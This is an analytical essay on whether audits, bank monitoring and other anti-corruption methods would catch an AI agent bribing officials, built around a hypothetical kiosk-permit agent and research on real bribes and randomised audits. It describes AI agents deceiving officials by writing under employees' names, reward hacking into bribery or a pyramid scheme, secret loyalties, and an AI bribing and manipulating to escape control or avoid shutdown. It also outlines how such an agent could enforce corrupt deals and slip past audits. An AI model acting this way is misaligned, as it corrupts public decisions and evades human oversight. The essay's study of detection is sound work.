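# How well existing anti-corruption detection would catch an AI system buying political influence

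## What an AI system buying influence would look like, and what it means to detect it

Political corruption is the abuse of public office for private gain, and buying an official decision is its plainest form. Governments, banks, auditors and journalists have developed many ways to catch people who do it, including audits of public spending, monitoring of bank payments, public registers of donations and lobbying, and protection for whistleblowers. They designed these methods with human payers in mind. An AI agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a payment account, can now hold a budget and spend it. As of December 2026, no confirmed case has come to light of an AI agent buying a politician or an official. Any estimate of whether existing methods would catch one therefore has to rely on how often they catch humans and on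 how AI agents behave when researchers give them money.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent manages a company that runs forty food kiosks in one city. The city requires a separate permit for every pavement site, and each permit takes about four months. The agent has a standing instruction to raise profit, and it calculates that a single permit covering all forty sites would be worth $400,000 a year. A five-member council committee will vote on the permit rule in the spring. The agent can spend $60,000 without approval.

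Parts of this story already exist. Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). These companies could sign contracts, own property and be sued, all within a supervised trial scheme (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The chairman of the House Oversight Committee has asked the state's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real money, has put agents in charge of shops and cafés. Its founder told Fortune (2026) that they hire staff and pass labour inspections with no human decision-maker. Its café in Stockholm comes closest to the kiosks. The AI manager there applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit, according to the firm's own account,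 quoted by Willison (2026). It also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under employees' names because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported. The emails were not bribes, but the officials who read them had every reason to think a person had sent them.

### Three ways to spend the money

The kiosk agent could offer the committee's chair $20,000 for a favourable vote. This would be a bribe, which is money or another benefit that someone gives an official in return for an official act. The chair, as the recipient, may get the money directly or through an intermediary, a person or company that takes it from the payer and passes it on. Some intermediaries are shell companies, which have no real business but can hold accounts and assets. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent with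 credit card details and access to a labour-hire platform can pay people to do things for it, so such an agent could have someone hand over cash. To detect a bribe, an outsider must notice a payment that both sides have reason to hide, and then connect it to the vote.

Or the agent could put the $20,000 into the chair's re-election campaign while hiding where it came from. The classic way to do this is through a straw donor, a person who gives someone else's money to a campaign under their own name. Unlike a bribe, a disguised donation often appears in a public filing, but the entry is false. To detect it, an outsider has to notice that the named donor is not the source of the money.

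The agent's last option is to spend openly. It hires a registered lobbyist, or pays for advertisements in favour of the new rule, and files whatever forms the law requires. Such spending is mostly lawful, and companies do a great deal of it. Barrientos, in *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, put AI firms' own spending on the 2026 American elections at $185 million, though people at the firms presumably chose the targets. There is usually no improper payment to find, so "detection" has to mean noticing who is behind the spending. Outsiders already often have trouble identifying a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. An AI agent adds a new difficulty, because a form can correctly name the kiosk company without showing that an agent picked the committee, set the budget and briefed the lobbyist.

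These routes can overlap. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), a simulation of politics with AI agents as the participants, interest groups can promise money to a legislator's campaign fund in exchange for a yes vote, and a rival group sees the offers before making its own. Many legal systems would treat such an explicit trade as bribery, even though the money goes to a campaign fund and the offers are public. Which route a payment belongs to therefore depends on whether there was a bargain and whether somebody hid the source, not on which account received the money.

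### Who is doing the buying

The same $20,000 can come from different kinds of buyer. An AI buyer is an AI agent that pays, or arranges payment, to influence a political decision, whether or not a human told it to. A principal is the person or organisation that an agent, human or AI, acts for. The important question about any AI buyer is what its principal asked for.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) drew a version of this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They separated misuse, in which people turn a capable AI system to harmful ends, from misalignment, in which the system applies its abilities harmfully without anyone intending it. Among the capabilities they said developers should test for was "political strategy", meaning the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence in settings with many actors. They suggested that a high score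 in forecasting competitions on world affairs would be evidence of it. They did not mention bribes, but they advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. They also noted that the user or paid humans can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks.

Suppose the kiosk company's owner tells the agent to bribe the chair. This is misuse, with the agent doing the work of a human fixer. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, cite research suggesting that even decent people behave less ethically when they act through an agent, so cheap AI fixers might raise the number of attempts. The case is still familiar to investigators, because a human had a motive and gave an instruction. It is harder if the agent secretly serves a principal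 the company doesn't know about. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the organisation that uses them while advancing someone else's aims. It is about seizing states with AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and the stakes in the kiosk case are much smaller. But an agent with a secret loyalty could arrange the same bribe, and an investigator who traced it to the kiosk company and stopped there would miss the principal behind it.

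Suppose instead that the owner said only "raise profit" and the agent settled on bribery by itself. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means reaching a set goal by a shortcut that nobody wanted. In Marino and Juels's main example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings of cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. (They also report a real and milder episode, in which researchers at Alibaba found that an agent in development had begun mining cryptocurrency without instructions.) Asking who gained from the new permit rule would still lead an investigator to the right company, even if nobody there knew about the payment. Whether the company is then held responsible is a legal question. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices,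 has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote the instructions and granted the authority. If courts agree, a company could not easily defend itself by blaming the software.

Marino and Juels are also the most explicit about bribery. In a table of dangerous capabilities, they take "political strategy" from Shevlane and colleagues and add that agents could use cryptocurrency to bribe officials. They argue that payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single institution controls, are hard to stop or reverse, and that the ledger shows addresses instead of names. A smart contract, a program on the ledger that pays out automatically when its conditions are met, could reassure a corrupt official who doesn't trust the payer. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that anyone has used it this way is thin. For the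 bribery of officials, the table cites only one technical paper on "cross chain bribery contracts" and no actual case. They also concede that the ledger's openness can expose users, and that authorities can exert control where users convert cryptocurrency back into ordinary money.

The remaining kind of AI buyer seeks power for itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sketch how an AI system much more intelligent than humans might escape control. It would first plan and gather resources, then gain influence through "manipulation of public opinion, bribery, and hacking", and finally disempower humanity. They suggest that it could steal cryptocurrency and use the funds to influence people. They offer these steps only as a rough sketch and say very little about bribery. If they are right about the motive, however, detection becomes harder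 because no company profits in a way that would point to the payer. Fear of punishment may also do little to deter the system, since Bengio and colleagues imagine that it might accept a high risk of discovery if it faced shutdown or replacement. The people it approaches could still expose it. Bengio and colleagues observe that trying to persuade the wrong person could leak part of the plan, and the same surely holds for trying to bribe one.

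Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that humans could lose political influence without any plot. They write that economic power sways politics through "lobbying, campaign donations, or even outright corruption", which nearly match the kiosk agent's three options. As AI systems take over more of the economy, more of that power would pass through them, and humans could lose influence step by step while each person and institution followed ordinary incentives. If ten thousand companies had agents that each spent a little on lobbying and declared all of it, investigators would find no offence. Shevlane and colleagues left such "structural risks" out of their scope because tests of a single model reveal little about them. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurement instead, including analysis of how far AI takes part in lobbying.

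These are all arguments about what could happen, and none includes an estimate of how often such payments would be discovered. The reported incidents don't provide one either. Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, reported that Anthropic's agents meddled with government websites during testing, but intrusion is a different offence from buying influence and leaves different evidence.

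### From payment to sanction

Catching a briber takes five successive steps, and a case can fail at any of them.

To be detected, a payment must first leave a trace, such as a bank record, a ledger entry, a message, or just the memory of an official who took the money. Next, someone must flag it. A bank may send the authorities a suspicious transaction report, which is a notice about a payment that looks criminal. An auditor may spot a red flag, which is a pattern in records that is more common in corrupt dealings than in honest ones. A colleague may tell someone about it. Detection happens when someone, whether a prosecutor or a reporter, then investigates and establishes that an improper payment took place.

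The step after detection is attribution, which means establishing who was really behind the payment. Banks must verify their customers' identities, through what are called know-your-customer checks, partly for this purpose. An AI buyer adds a step to attribution. After finding the account holder, investigators must still learn whether an agent made the payment and what its principal had told it. The last step is a sanction, such as a fine, a prosecution or a ban from public contracts.

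The chance of reaching the end is the product of the chances at each link, where every chance is conditional on the case having survived so far:

P(sanction) = P(trace) × P(flag, given a trace) × P(confirmation, given a flag) × P(payer identified, given confirmation) × P(sanction, given an identified payer)

The figures below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Stage | Chance, given the stage before | Chance of getting this far |
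|---|---|---|
| The payment leaves a trace | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Someone flags it | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Someone investigates and confirms it | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Investigators identify the payer | 0.60 | 0.054 |
| A sanction follows | 0.70 | 0.038 |

Only one of these links looks weak, yet only nine payments in a hundred count as detected and fewer than four end in a sanction. The gain from an improvement depends on which link it strengthens. Doubling the chance of a flag from 0.20 to 0.40 doubles every figure below it, while ensuring that every payment leaves a trace raises the final figure only from 3.8 to 4.2 per cent. On most blockchains, for example, a cryptocurrency payment is almost certain to leave a trace because the ledger publicly records every transfer. The difficulty is in flagging the payment and identifying who controls the address.

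Multiplying a string of probabilities can easily produce a number that is too small. One mistake is to use unconditional probabilities. The 0.60 in the table is the chance of naming the payer among cases that investigators have already confirmed, and those are probably the clumsier ones. Another is to forget that a payment can come to light in several ways. If a bank would flag 15 per cent of payments and an insider would report 6 per cent, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (0.85 × 0.94), or about 20 per cent. An AI buyer might make some of these ways less likely to work and others more likely. It needs fewer human accomplices who could confess, but the company that operates it may hold logs of every step it took.

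Declared spending almost certainly leaves a trace, because it appears in a public filing. But a lawful payment gives people little reason to flag it, and there may be no sanction to impose. The remaining step is to attribute the spending to the AI system.

### Rates, and the cases nobody sees

A detection rate is the share of all improper payments or schemes, known and unknown, that someone detects. It is hard to interpret without its unit, such as per year or per scheme. Suppose an official takes money from the same company every year for five years, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds out. The chance that someone finds out within the five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. One study could therefore report 10 per cent per year and another 41 per cent per scheme for the same facts.

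Whether detection is measured per payment or per series of payments matters even more for a buyer that can copy itself and work around the clock. If an agent makes twenty independent payments, each with a 9 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one is 85 per cent. But the payments may well not be independent, because twenty payments made by one agent in one way could all share the same flaw or all escape detection for the same reason. In the extreme case, the chance of detecting any of them is still 9 per cent.

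A worse problem is that the total number of schemes is unknown. If D is the number of detected schemes and U the number of undetected ones, the detection rate is D / (D + U), and court files contain only D. Thirty convictions would mean a rate of 30 per cent if another 70 schemes escaped detection, but 3 per cent if another 970 did. More convictions next year could mean better policing or more bribery. Researchers therefore have to estimate U from something other than detected cases, for instance by auditing places chosen at random, posing as customers, or studying a briber's private ledgers once these have become public.

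For AI buyers, D is zero as far as anyone has confirmed. The record would look the same if no AI agent had ever paid an official, or if a few had and investigators had recorded the company or account holder and closed the case.

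## Records of bribes actually paid: prices, and how the payments came to light

The few researchers who have learned what actual bribes cost obtained a payer's own records, persuaded payers to let them watch, or collected amounts from investigators' files. Their figures help show whether an AI buyer could afford political influence. The sources also show how payers and recipients protect themselves against each other, which matters for detection because these precautions tend to leave evidence.

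### Montesinos's receipts

The best-documented buyer of political influence is probably Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori. He made judges, politicians and media owners sign for their money, and he filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts, contracts and tapes, along with testimony and Peruvian press reports, to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

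| Recipients | Usual bribe per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | about $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Owners of the three largest private television channels | $500,000–1,500,000 | over $3 million (all channels) |

The figures for judges are the weakest, because McMillan and Zoido had to assume that the payments were monthly and guessed the amounts for judges for whom they had no receipts. The figures for politicians are also uncertain. The records list $15,000 a month for one congressman, but Montesinos's bookkeeper said he received $30,000.

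Even allowing for such doubt, television owners received far more than anyone else. McMillan and Zoido calculate that a typical owner got about 100 times as much as a politician, and a politician somewhat more than a judge. The ratio fits Channel 4, which had the most viewers and received $1.5 million a month, compared with $15,000 for a typical politician. Channel 2 received $500,000, about 33 times the politician's amount. Channel 4 alone received five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

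McMillan and Zoido infer from these prices which check on the government mattered most. They reason that Montesinos must have feared television more than Congress or the courts, because he was willing to pay far more to silence it. The channels were deep in debt, which by most accounts made their owners more willing to sell. This weakens the objection that television bribes were larger simply because the owners were richer and a few thousand dollars would not have interested them.

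Bargaining power better explains the prices. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch parties and five more to stay in theirs and inform for him. He needed only some of the 69 opposition members, so he could replace anyone who asked for too much. Similarly, he needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. But he needed every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could broadcast what the others hid. Each owner could therefore demand a large share of what complete control was worth to Montesinos.

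McMillan and Zoido add that television can set off a public revolt, the strongest sanction of all. People are reluctant to protest alone, but from a broadcast they learn both what the government has done and that everybody else now knows it. This is plausible, but we can't prove it from the prices, because the need to buy every channel would have made television expensive even if judges had been just as dangerous to the regime.

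The way the scheme collapsed is stronger evidence. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to change sides. Nobody knows how the tape left Montesinos's office. The opposition congressman played it at a press conference, and Channel N, a small cable station and the only private channel Montesinos had not bribed, showed it repeatedly. The larger channels followed, despite his threats, and the government fell. More than 1,400 people later faced criminal charges.

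Channel 2, then under a different owner, had reported as early as 1997 that Montesinos's tax returns showed an income far above his salary. The government stripped that owner of his citizenship, and a friendly judge gave control of the channel to shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Montesinos was already paying the people who should have investigated the report. An AI buyer that paid one official in a country with independent courts and newspapers would not have that protection.

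### Bribes that researchers watched

Most bribes are far smaller than these. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) sent surveyors to ride with truck drivers on 304 trips to and from Aceh, an Indonesian province where a 30-year civil war had just ended. The surveyors saw more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. The drivers knew who the surveyors were, but the officers apparently took them for drivers' assistants.

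Bribes and protection money came to about $40 a trip, or 13 per cent of its cost. At a typical checkpoint the driver handed over between $0.55 and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes. Officers mentioned an actual offence in fewer than 0.5 per cent of these exchanges. Olken and Barron also interviewed twelve drivers who had just finished other trips, and these drivers reported more than twice as much in bribes as the surveyors were recording at the time. The sample is small, but the drivers had a motive to exaggerate, since their bosses gave them the money for bribes and they kept whatever was left.

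Olken and Barron could see how prices respond to the number of sellers because the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh under the peace agreement. On one route, the number of checkpoints inside the province fell from about 30 to two or three. Officers in the neighbouring province, where there was no withdrawal, then charged more. A 10 per cent drop in the number of checkpoints on the route went with a rise of roughly 5 to 8 per cent in the average bribe in that province. Prices on this route also rose by 16 per cent between the start of a trip and its end, presumably because a driver who has already paid everyone else has more to lose by turning back. Anyone who needs several officials to approve something in sequence, including an AI buyer, should expect the last one to ask for the most.

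*Corruption and firm behavior* (Sequeira and Djankov, 2014) examines bribery through intermediaries, using data on 1,300 shipments through the ports of Maputo in Mozambique and Durban in South Africa. The law there requires importers to deal with customs through a clearing agent, who handles the paperwork and, in practice, the bribes. Eight of these agents recorded what they paid. In Maputo 53 per cent of shipments involved a bribe, against about 35 per cent in Durban. The average bribe in Maputo was almost three times as large as in Durban, and came to around a quarter of a customs official's monthly salary. Importers who bribed their way out of a tariff often paid only 0.2 per cent of the duty they owed.

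To check the agents' records, Sequeira and Djankov sent observers to shadow them at random times. With an observer present, the agents reported 15 per cent fewer bribes, and smaller ones. The observers thought some officials had held back in front of a stranger. If they were right, studies that rely on a witness will tend to undercount bribes.

### What companies paid and gained

Researchers cannot watch officials being bribed, so Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis, in *What determines the return to bribery?*, studied cases that authorities had investigated, not all of which ended in convictions. They started with 737 cases and could use 195, in which 131 listed companies had reportedly bribed officials in 60 countries. The median bribe was $4 million and the mean $21 million, in 2005 dollars. Where they knew the size of the contract, the median bribe was 2.6 per cent of it.

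They measured a company's gain from a contract by how much more its shares rose than the market in the days around the announcement. An earlier draft, *How much do firms pay as bribes* (2012), illustrates the method with Elf Aquitaine, a French oil company that reportedly paid $46 million to a prominent German politician to obtain refinery assets. Elf's market value rose by $327 million around the key dates, so its net gain was $281 million.

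Few companies did so well. The median net gain was slightly below zero, while a few very large gains pulled the mean up to $122 million. Across the whole sample, each extra dollar of bribe was associated with about $6 to $9 of extra market value. That is not much more than the roughly $5 that American universities gained per dollar of lawful lobbying in a study Cheung and colleagues cite. Large bribes may simply go with large contracts, so a company could not necessarily have raised its profits by offering more.

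The Brazilian construction company Odebrecht is the largest single case. It admitted in 2016 to bribing 600 officials in 12 countries, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *What the Odebrecht Case Teaches* (2021). Campos, Engel and colleagues (2019), in *Renegotiations and Corruption in Infrastructure*, report that it paid $788 million in bribes and that the US Department of Justice put the resulting profit at $2.4 billion, or about three dollars for each dollar paid. The bribes averaged $1.3 million per official. Campos and colleagues later found, in *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* (2021), that bribes came to only one or two per cent of a project's cost.

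Cheung and colleagues also recorded how each case came to light. In 32 per cent of them, investigators started with the official rather than the company, typically after a change of government in the official's country. Another 19 per cent emerged from unrelated investigations. Companies disclosed 14 per cent, whistleblowers and the press accounted for 7 per cent each, and competitors or other interested parties for 5 per cent. These percentages cover only cases that surfaced, so they don't measure how likely any given bribe was to surface.

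These records suggest which detection methods would also work against an AI buyer. An investigation that begins with an official's unexplained wealth should work about as well whoever paid, at least until investigators try to identify the payer. Competitors who lose a contract would still have reason to complain. Disclosure by the company and whistleblowing on the payer's side are more doubtful, because managers and employees can't report a bribe they don't know about.

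### The prices nobody recorded

All these prices come from places where records survived or researchers were present. In their 2012 draft, Cheung and colleagues note that such a sample leaves out companies that settled with the authorities without publicity, companies that paid or offered a bribe and got nothing, and, most importantly, companies that nobody caught. They also had to drop many bribes for permits, tax relief and small contracts because no public announcement showed when the company received the favour, which would also have ruled out the kiosk company's permit.

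In the final version they argue that the problem is limited. In over half the cases, detection seemed unrelated to the company's characteristics, so the companies that escaped may resemble those that were caught. That is a fair defence for comparing companies, but it is less convincing for the general level of prices, because an official who takes millions is surely more likely to attract attention than one who takes thousands. The cases they could use also involved larger bribes than the ones they had to drop. For both reasons, their median of $4 million is likely to be much too high as a guide to ordinary bribery.

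The Peruvian prices could be misleading in the opposite direction. Montesinos ran the secret police, tapped telephones and blackmailed people with films of their sexual indiscretions. A judge who took $5,000 a month from him may have been thinking about what would happen if he refused, so a buyer who could offer only money might have to pay more.

### Whether money would be the limit

Even allowing generously for these errors, many political decisions look cheap. At Kouri's price, the kiosk agent's $60,000 would buy a national legislator for four months. Peru's congressional majority cost less than $300,000 a month. US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, but many medium-sized companies could still afford that. A city councillor presumably costs less than a member of Congress.

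An AI buyer would need far more money to do what Montesinos did with television. His bookkeeper said $8 million to $9 million a month was going to the intelligence service by 2000, much of it from secret budgets and illegal businesses. He still could not buy everyone. The former owner of Channel 2 said he had turned down $19 million. Channel N belonged to a newspaper family who valued their reputation, and McMillan and Zoido suspect that no offer would have persuaded them.

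Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to buying a single vote or permit for a buyer with a company's bank account. If a company that deploys an agent limited its spending to $60,000, the limit would prevent the median bribe in Cheung and colleagues' sample, but not a bribe to the chair of a council committee. The agent would find it harder to find an official who will sell, and then to make sure that both of them keep their word.

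### Why bribers keep receipts

Courts won't enforce a bribe, so whoever acts first can be cheated. A judge who takes $10,000 in advance can keep it and do nothing, and a payer who waits for the ruling can then refuse to pay. Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002), in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, argue that people get around this problem by building corrupt deals on top of lawful relationships. Two people who already do business together, or who belong to the same party, have something to lose if one cheats.

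Montesinos used nearly every method available to make sure the people he bribed kept their promises. He paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke a promise would lose the remaining payments. Congressmen who changed sides signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a written promise to support it. He secretly compared their signatures with those on their identity cards. Channel 2's contract gave him a veto over all political content. Each month he paid the channel half a million dollars, and it gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he was to destroy once the channel had done its part. His staff transcribed broadcasts around the clock so he could check that he was getting what he had paid for.

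The contracts had no legal force, but they recorded everyone's guilt, so anyone who denounced Montesinos would expose himself too. The tapes also stopped Fujimori from dismissing him. When the Kouri tape came out, Montesinos reminded the television owners of their shared exposure, telling them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." But the records that kept accomplices quiet could also be used to convict them, and one stolen tape was enough to undo the whole arrangement. Bribers face this trade-off whenever they try to make a deal more secure.

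People who pay small bribes sometimes need records too. At one weigh station near Aceh, drivers could buy a date-stamped coupon from a criminal organisation for about $16. They then paid the attendants a flat $5.50, however overloaded the truck was. The coupon proved that the driver had paid, and Olken and Barron suggest it may also have let senior officials count the trucks and claim their share from the attendants.

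Large companies rely more on timing. Cheung and colleagues could date the payments in 83 of their cases. Companies paid the official only after the contract was awarded in 57 per cent of these, partly before and partly after in 36 per cent, and entirely in advance in 7 per cent, so the official usually had to trust the payer. Every foreign bribe whose route Cheung and colleagues could trace went through a local intermediary, and the company recorded it as a fee or commission.

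### Whether an AI buyer could make the bargain hold

An official who receives an offer from an unknown payer worries that the money may never come and that the offer may be a police trap. A human fixer can ease both worries through shared friends or years of earlier favours. An AI buyer has neither, so it would have trouble getting an official to act first and wait for the money. It could pay in advance, but then it would have no remedy if the official did nothing.

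Officials would also have little leverage over an AI agent. Montesinos's accomplices could threaten to incriminate him along with themselves, but an AI agent has no career or liberty to lose. An official might fear its logs even more than a hidden camera, because the official can't know what they contain or who will read them.

How serious this is depends on whom the agent acts for. The city can inspect or close the kiosk company's forty sites, which gives the committee's chair the kind of hold over the company that Lambsdorff and Teksoz describe. The chair, like the officials who read the Stockholm café's emails, may also not realise that software is involved. An AI system seeking power for itself, with no company behind it, has neither advantage.

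Automation solves part of the problem. An agent can easily pay in instalments, and it can follow council minutes or news broadcasts at almost no cost, whereas Montesinos needed a staff. The smart contracts that Marino and Juels discuss could guarantee payment, but only if the program can verify that the official has delivered. It could check a public vote, but it would struggle to tell whether the chair had privately pressured a colleague. Guaranteed payment also wouldn't reassure an official who fears a trap.

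Strangers can bribe each other when the deal is simple enough, as they do at ports. Sequeira and Djankov asked clearing agents about 94 shipments through Maputo, and the agent dealt frequently with the same official in fewer than 20 per cent of them. Bribery flourished anyway, probably because the bribe and the favour were exchanged more or less at once and, in tariff evasion, both sides gained. But South African importers whose goods attracted unpredictable bribe demands in Maputo travelled an extra 319 kilometres on average to avoid the port. In the most extreme case, the detour could cost three times as much as the bribe. An AI buyer would therefore probably manage a routine payment to a customs clerk quite well, but struggle with a one-off deal over a council vote.

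An AI buyer could hire someone the official already trusts, as importers and multinational companies do. This would make the bargain safer for the official, but it would give the AI a human accomplice who could inform on it. Lambsdorff has argued that because corrupt partners fear betrayal, reformers should make betrayal more likely, and McMillan and Zoido likewise suggest immunity and cash rewards for insiders who come forward. Such offers wouldn't influence the AI, but they could tempt the intermediary and the official. If the company stores the AI's logs where the AI can't alter them, investigators might also have evidence close to Montesinos's tapes to support the informer's account.

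## Audit experiments: what inspectors find when they look

Most of the large bribes researchers know about came to light because something went wrong for the people who paid or took them. Auditors can find schemes that nobody has reported, but ordinary audit results are a poor guide to how much corruption there is or how well audits reduce it. Auditors usually go where they already suspect trouble, so the places they audit will look worse than the others even if the audits are very effective. Choosing towns by lottery removes this bias. Audited and unaudited towns should then be alike on average in every other way, so any later difference in corruption is probably due to the audits.

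Researchers have used lotteries of this kind in Indonesia, Brazil and India. The results are good evidence about officials who steal public money or rig tenders, but weaker evidence about officials who sell their votes, which the kiosk agent is trying to buy.

### Digging up the road

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project, more than its usual annual budget. The government's audit agency normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random, Olken's staff announced before building began that the project was certain to be audited and that the auditors would present their findings at a public village meeting.

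To find out how much money went missing, Olken needed a measure that didn't depend on the auditors. Once a road was finished, engineers dug ten square holes in it at random points, each 40 centimetres across, and measured how much of each material they found. Multiplying by the length and width of the road gave the total quantities. Surveyors collected three to five local prices for each material and asked workers what the project had paid them. Together these figures gave an estimate of what the road had really cost, which Olken compared with the village's accounts:

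share missing ≈ log(reported spending) − log(estimated real spending)

Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also had four short test roads built, with every load measured beforehand, to learn how much disappears when nobody is stealing.

About 28 per cent of the spending on roads was missing in villages without the audit threat, compared with about 19 per cent in villages that expected an audit. Olken calculated the reduction in several ways and puts it at roughly eight percentage points, although one method gave only 4.8 points and was not statistically significant. Almost all the missing money came from villages overstating how much material they had used. They reported prices accurately, presumably because anyone can ask what gravel costs, while hardly anyone will dig up a road to measure how much is in it.

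The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those that had only received the warning.

The auditors' findings help explain why a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. They reported at least one problem in 90 per cent of the villages, but most of the problems were in the paperwork. Half the villages had not kept their daily ledger properly, 38 per cent had broken the tender rules, and 17 per cent lacked receipts. Villages with better paperwork did have less money missing, but a lost receipt for 300 sacks of cement doesn't prove that anybody stole the cement. In terms of the five steps from payment to sanction, the auditors raised many flags but could confirm very few of them. Because they flagged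 nine villages in ten, a flag also did little to distinguish theft from bad bookkeeping.

Olken also tried a cheaper alternative. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but total missing spending barely changed. Theft of wages fell sharply while theft of materials did not, even though villagers seem to have known more about the missing materials. Olken's explanation is that workers came to defend their own pay, whereas the harm from a thinner road was shared across the village, so no one had a strong personal reason to object. If he is right, the people most likely to challenge the kiosk company's new permit are rival vendors who would lose business, and the general public probably wouldn't get involved.

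### Brazil's lottery

Brazil has run the largest test. Since 2003 its federal comptroller's office has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal funds. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. A municipality's chance of being drawn in any one lottery averaged 1.3 per cent, but the draws were frequent. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, a mayor's chance of being audited during one term was between 8.6 and 26.4 per cent, depending on the state.

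Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan first used the lottery to study voters. By chance, some towns received their audit results before the 2004 elections and others afterwards. J-PAL's *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits* reports that voters who had the results in time turned against mayors with many corrupt acts on record, and that the effect was stronger where local radio carried the news. In later work, Ferraz and Finan found much more corruption among second-term mayors, who could not run for re-election.

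Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied whether an audit has effects years later. Nobody can observe corruption in a town without auditing it, so they compared towns on their second or later audit with towns on their first. Towns with an earlier audit had 7.9 per cent fewer corrupt acts, but no less mismanagement. The earlier audit also raised the yearly chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by half a percentage point from a base of 2.6 per cent, an increase of about 20 per cent. Most of that increase came in places with their own judicial district.

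Both groups of towns faced the same chance of a future audit, so the mayors who reduced corruption were not responding to a higher risk. Avis and colleagues think the first audit taught them that the risk was more serious than they had assumed. Mayors of neighbouring towns learned too, if they could hear about the audit. Each additional audited neighbour was associated with 7.5 per cent less corruption in towns with an AM radio station, and with no detectable change in towns without local media.

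To work out whether mayors feared voters or prosecutors, Avis and colleagues built a small model. A mayor chooses how much effort *e* to put into stealing, and the cost of this, in legal risk and lost reputation, is e²/2γ. A large γ means that stealing is easy and safe. Each extra unit of effort brings in one unit of money and costs e/γ, so a mayor in a final term, with no election to worry about, stops at e = γ. A first-term mayor also wants to be re-elected and chooses

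e = γ × [1 − βχη(γ/2 + E)]

Here β is the weight the mayor gives to the next term, χ is the chance that voters learn of the theft, η is how strongly they react, and the last bracket is the value of a second term, including the pleasure of holding office, E. If audits worked through voters, χ would rise, first-term mayors would steal less, and voters would vote out some of the worst. If audits worked through courts and reputation, γ would fall and mayors would steal less in both terms.

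The data fit a fall in γ much better. In the 2016 paper, consequences other than losing elections account for 94 per cent of the reduction, while in J-PAL's summary of the published version, legal consequences account for nearly 72 per cent. The share depends on modelling choices. Voters had reacted in 2004, but Avis and colleagues found no sign that they did in the later elections. One possible reason is that the comptroller's office had by then replaced its short summaries, which journalists could use as press releases, with full reports.

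### One audit from start to finish

An audit of Chaval, a municipality in the north-eastern state of Ceará, shows what this system can detect. After the lottery selected the town, the comptroller's office listed the federal money the town had received over the previous three to four years and drew a random set of projects to inspect. One of the 25 inspection orders concerned school buses.

The auditors first checked withdrawals from the account. They found that a representative of the mayor had withdrawn 1,200 reais by cheque and could not show what the money had bought, which they classed as a moderate irregularity. They then compared the tender documents with the contract. The firm that got the contract did not match the original proposal, and the contract amount differed from the offer. They classed this as a severe irregularity. In every audit, the central office publishes the report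 and sends it to prosecutors, the federal police and the local legislature, among others.

In each case, auditors found a mismatch between two things that should have agreed: a withdrawal and a receipt, a bid and a contract, or, in Olken's villages, the accounts and the road. An auditor who can examine both can find the mismatch without a confession or an informer.

Suppose now that the kiosk agent has paid the committee's chair $20,000, the council has passed the new permit rule, and the same auditors arrive. They compare the permit fees the city should have collected with the fees in its bank account, and the amounts match. They look for rigged tenders, but the city has bought nothing from the kiosk company. One permit may bring in less than forty did, but the council voted for that. The bribe went from one private account to another, so it took no money from the public accounts. The auditors'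 usual comparisons, however carefully done, would give them no reason to look at the chair.

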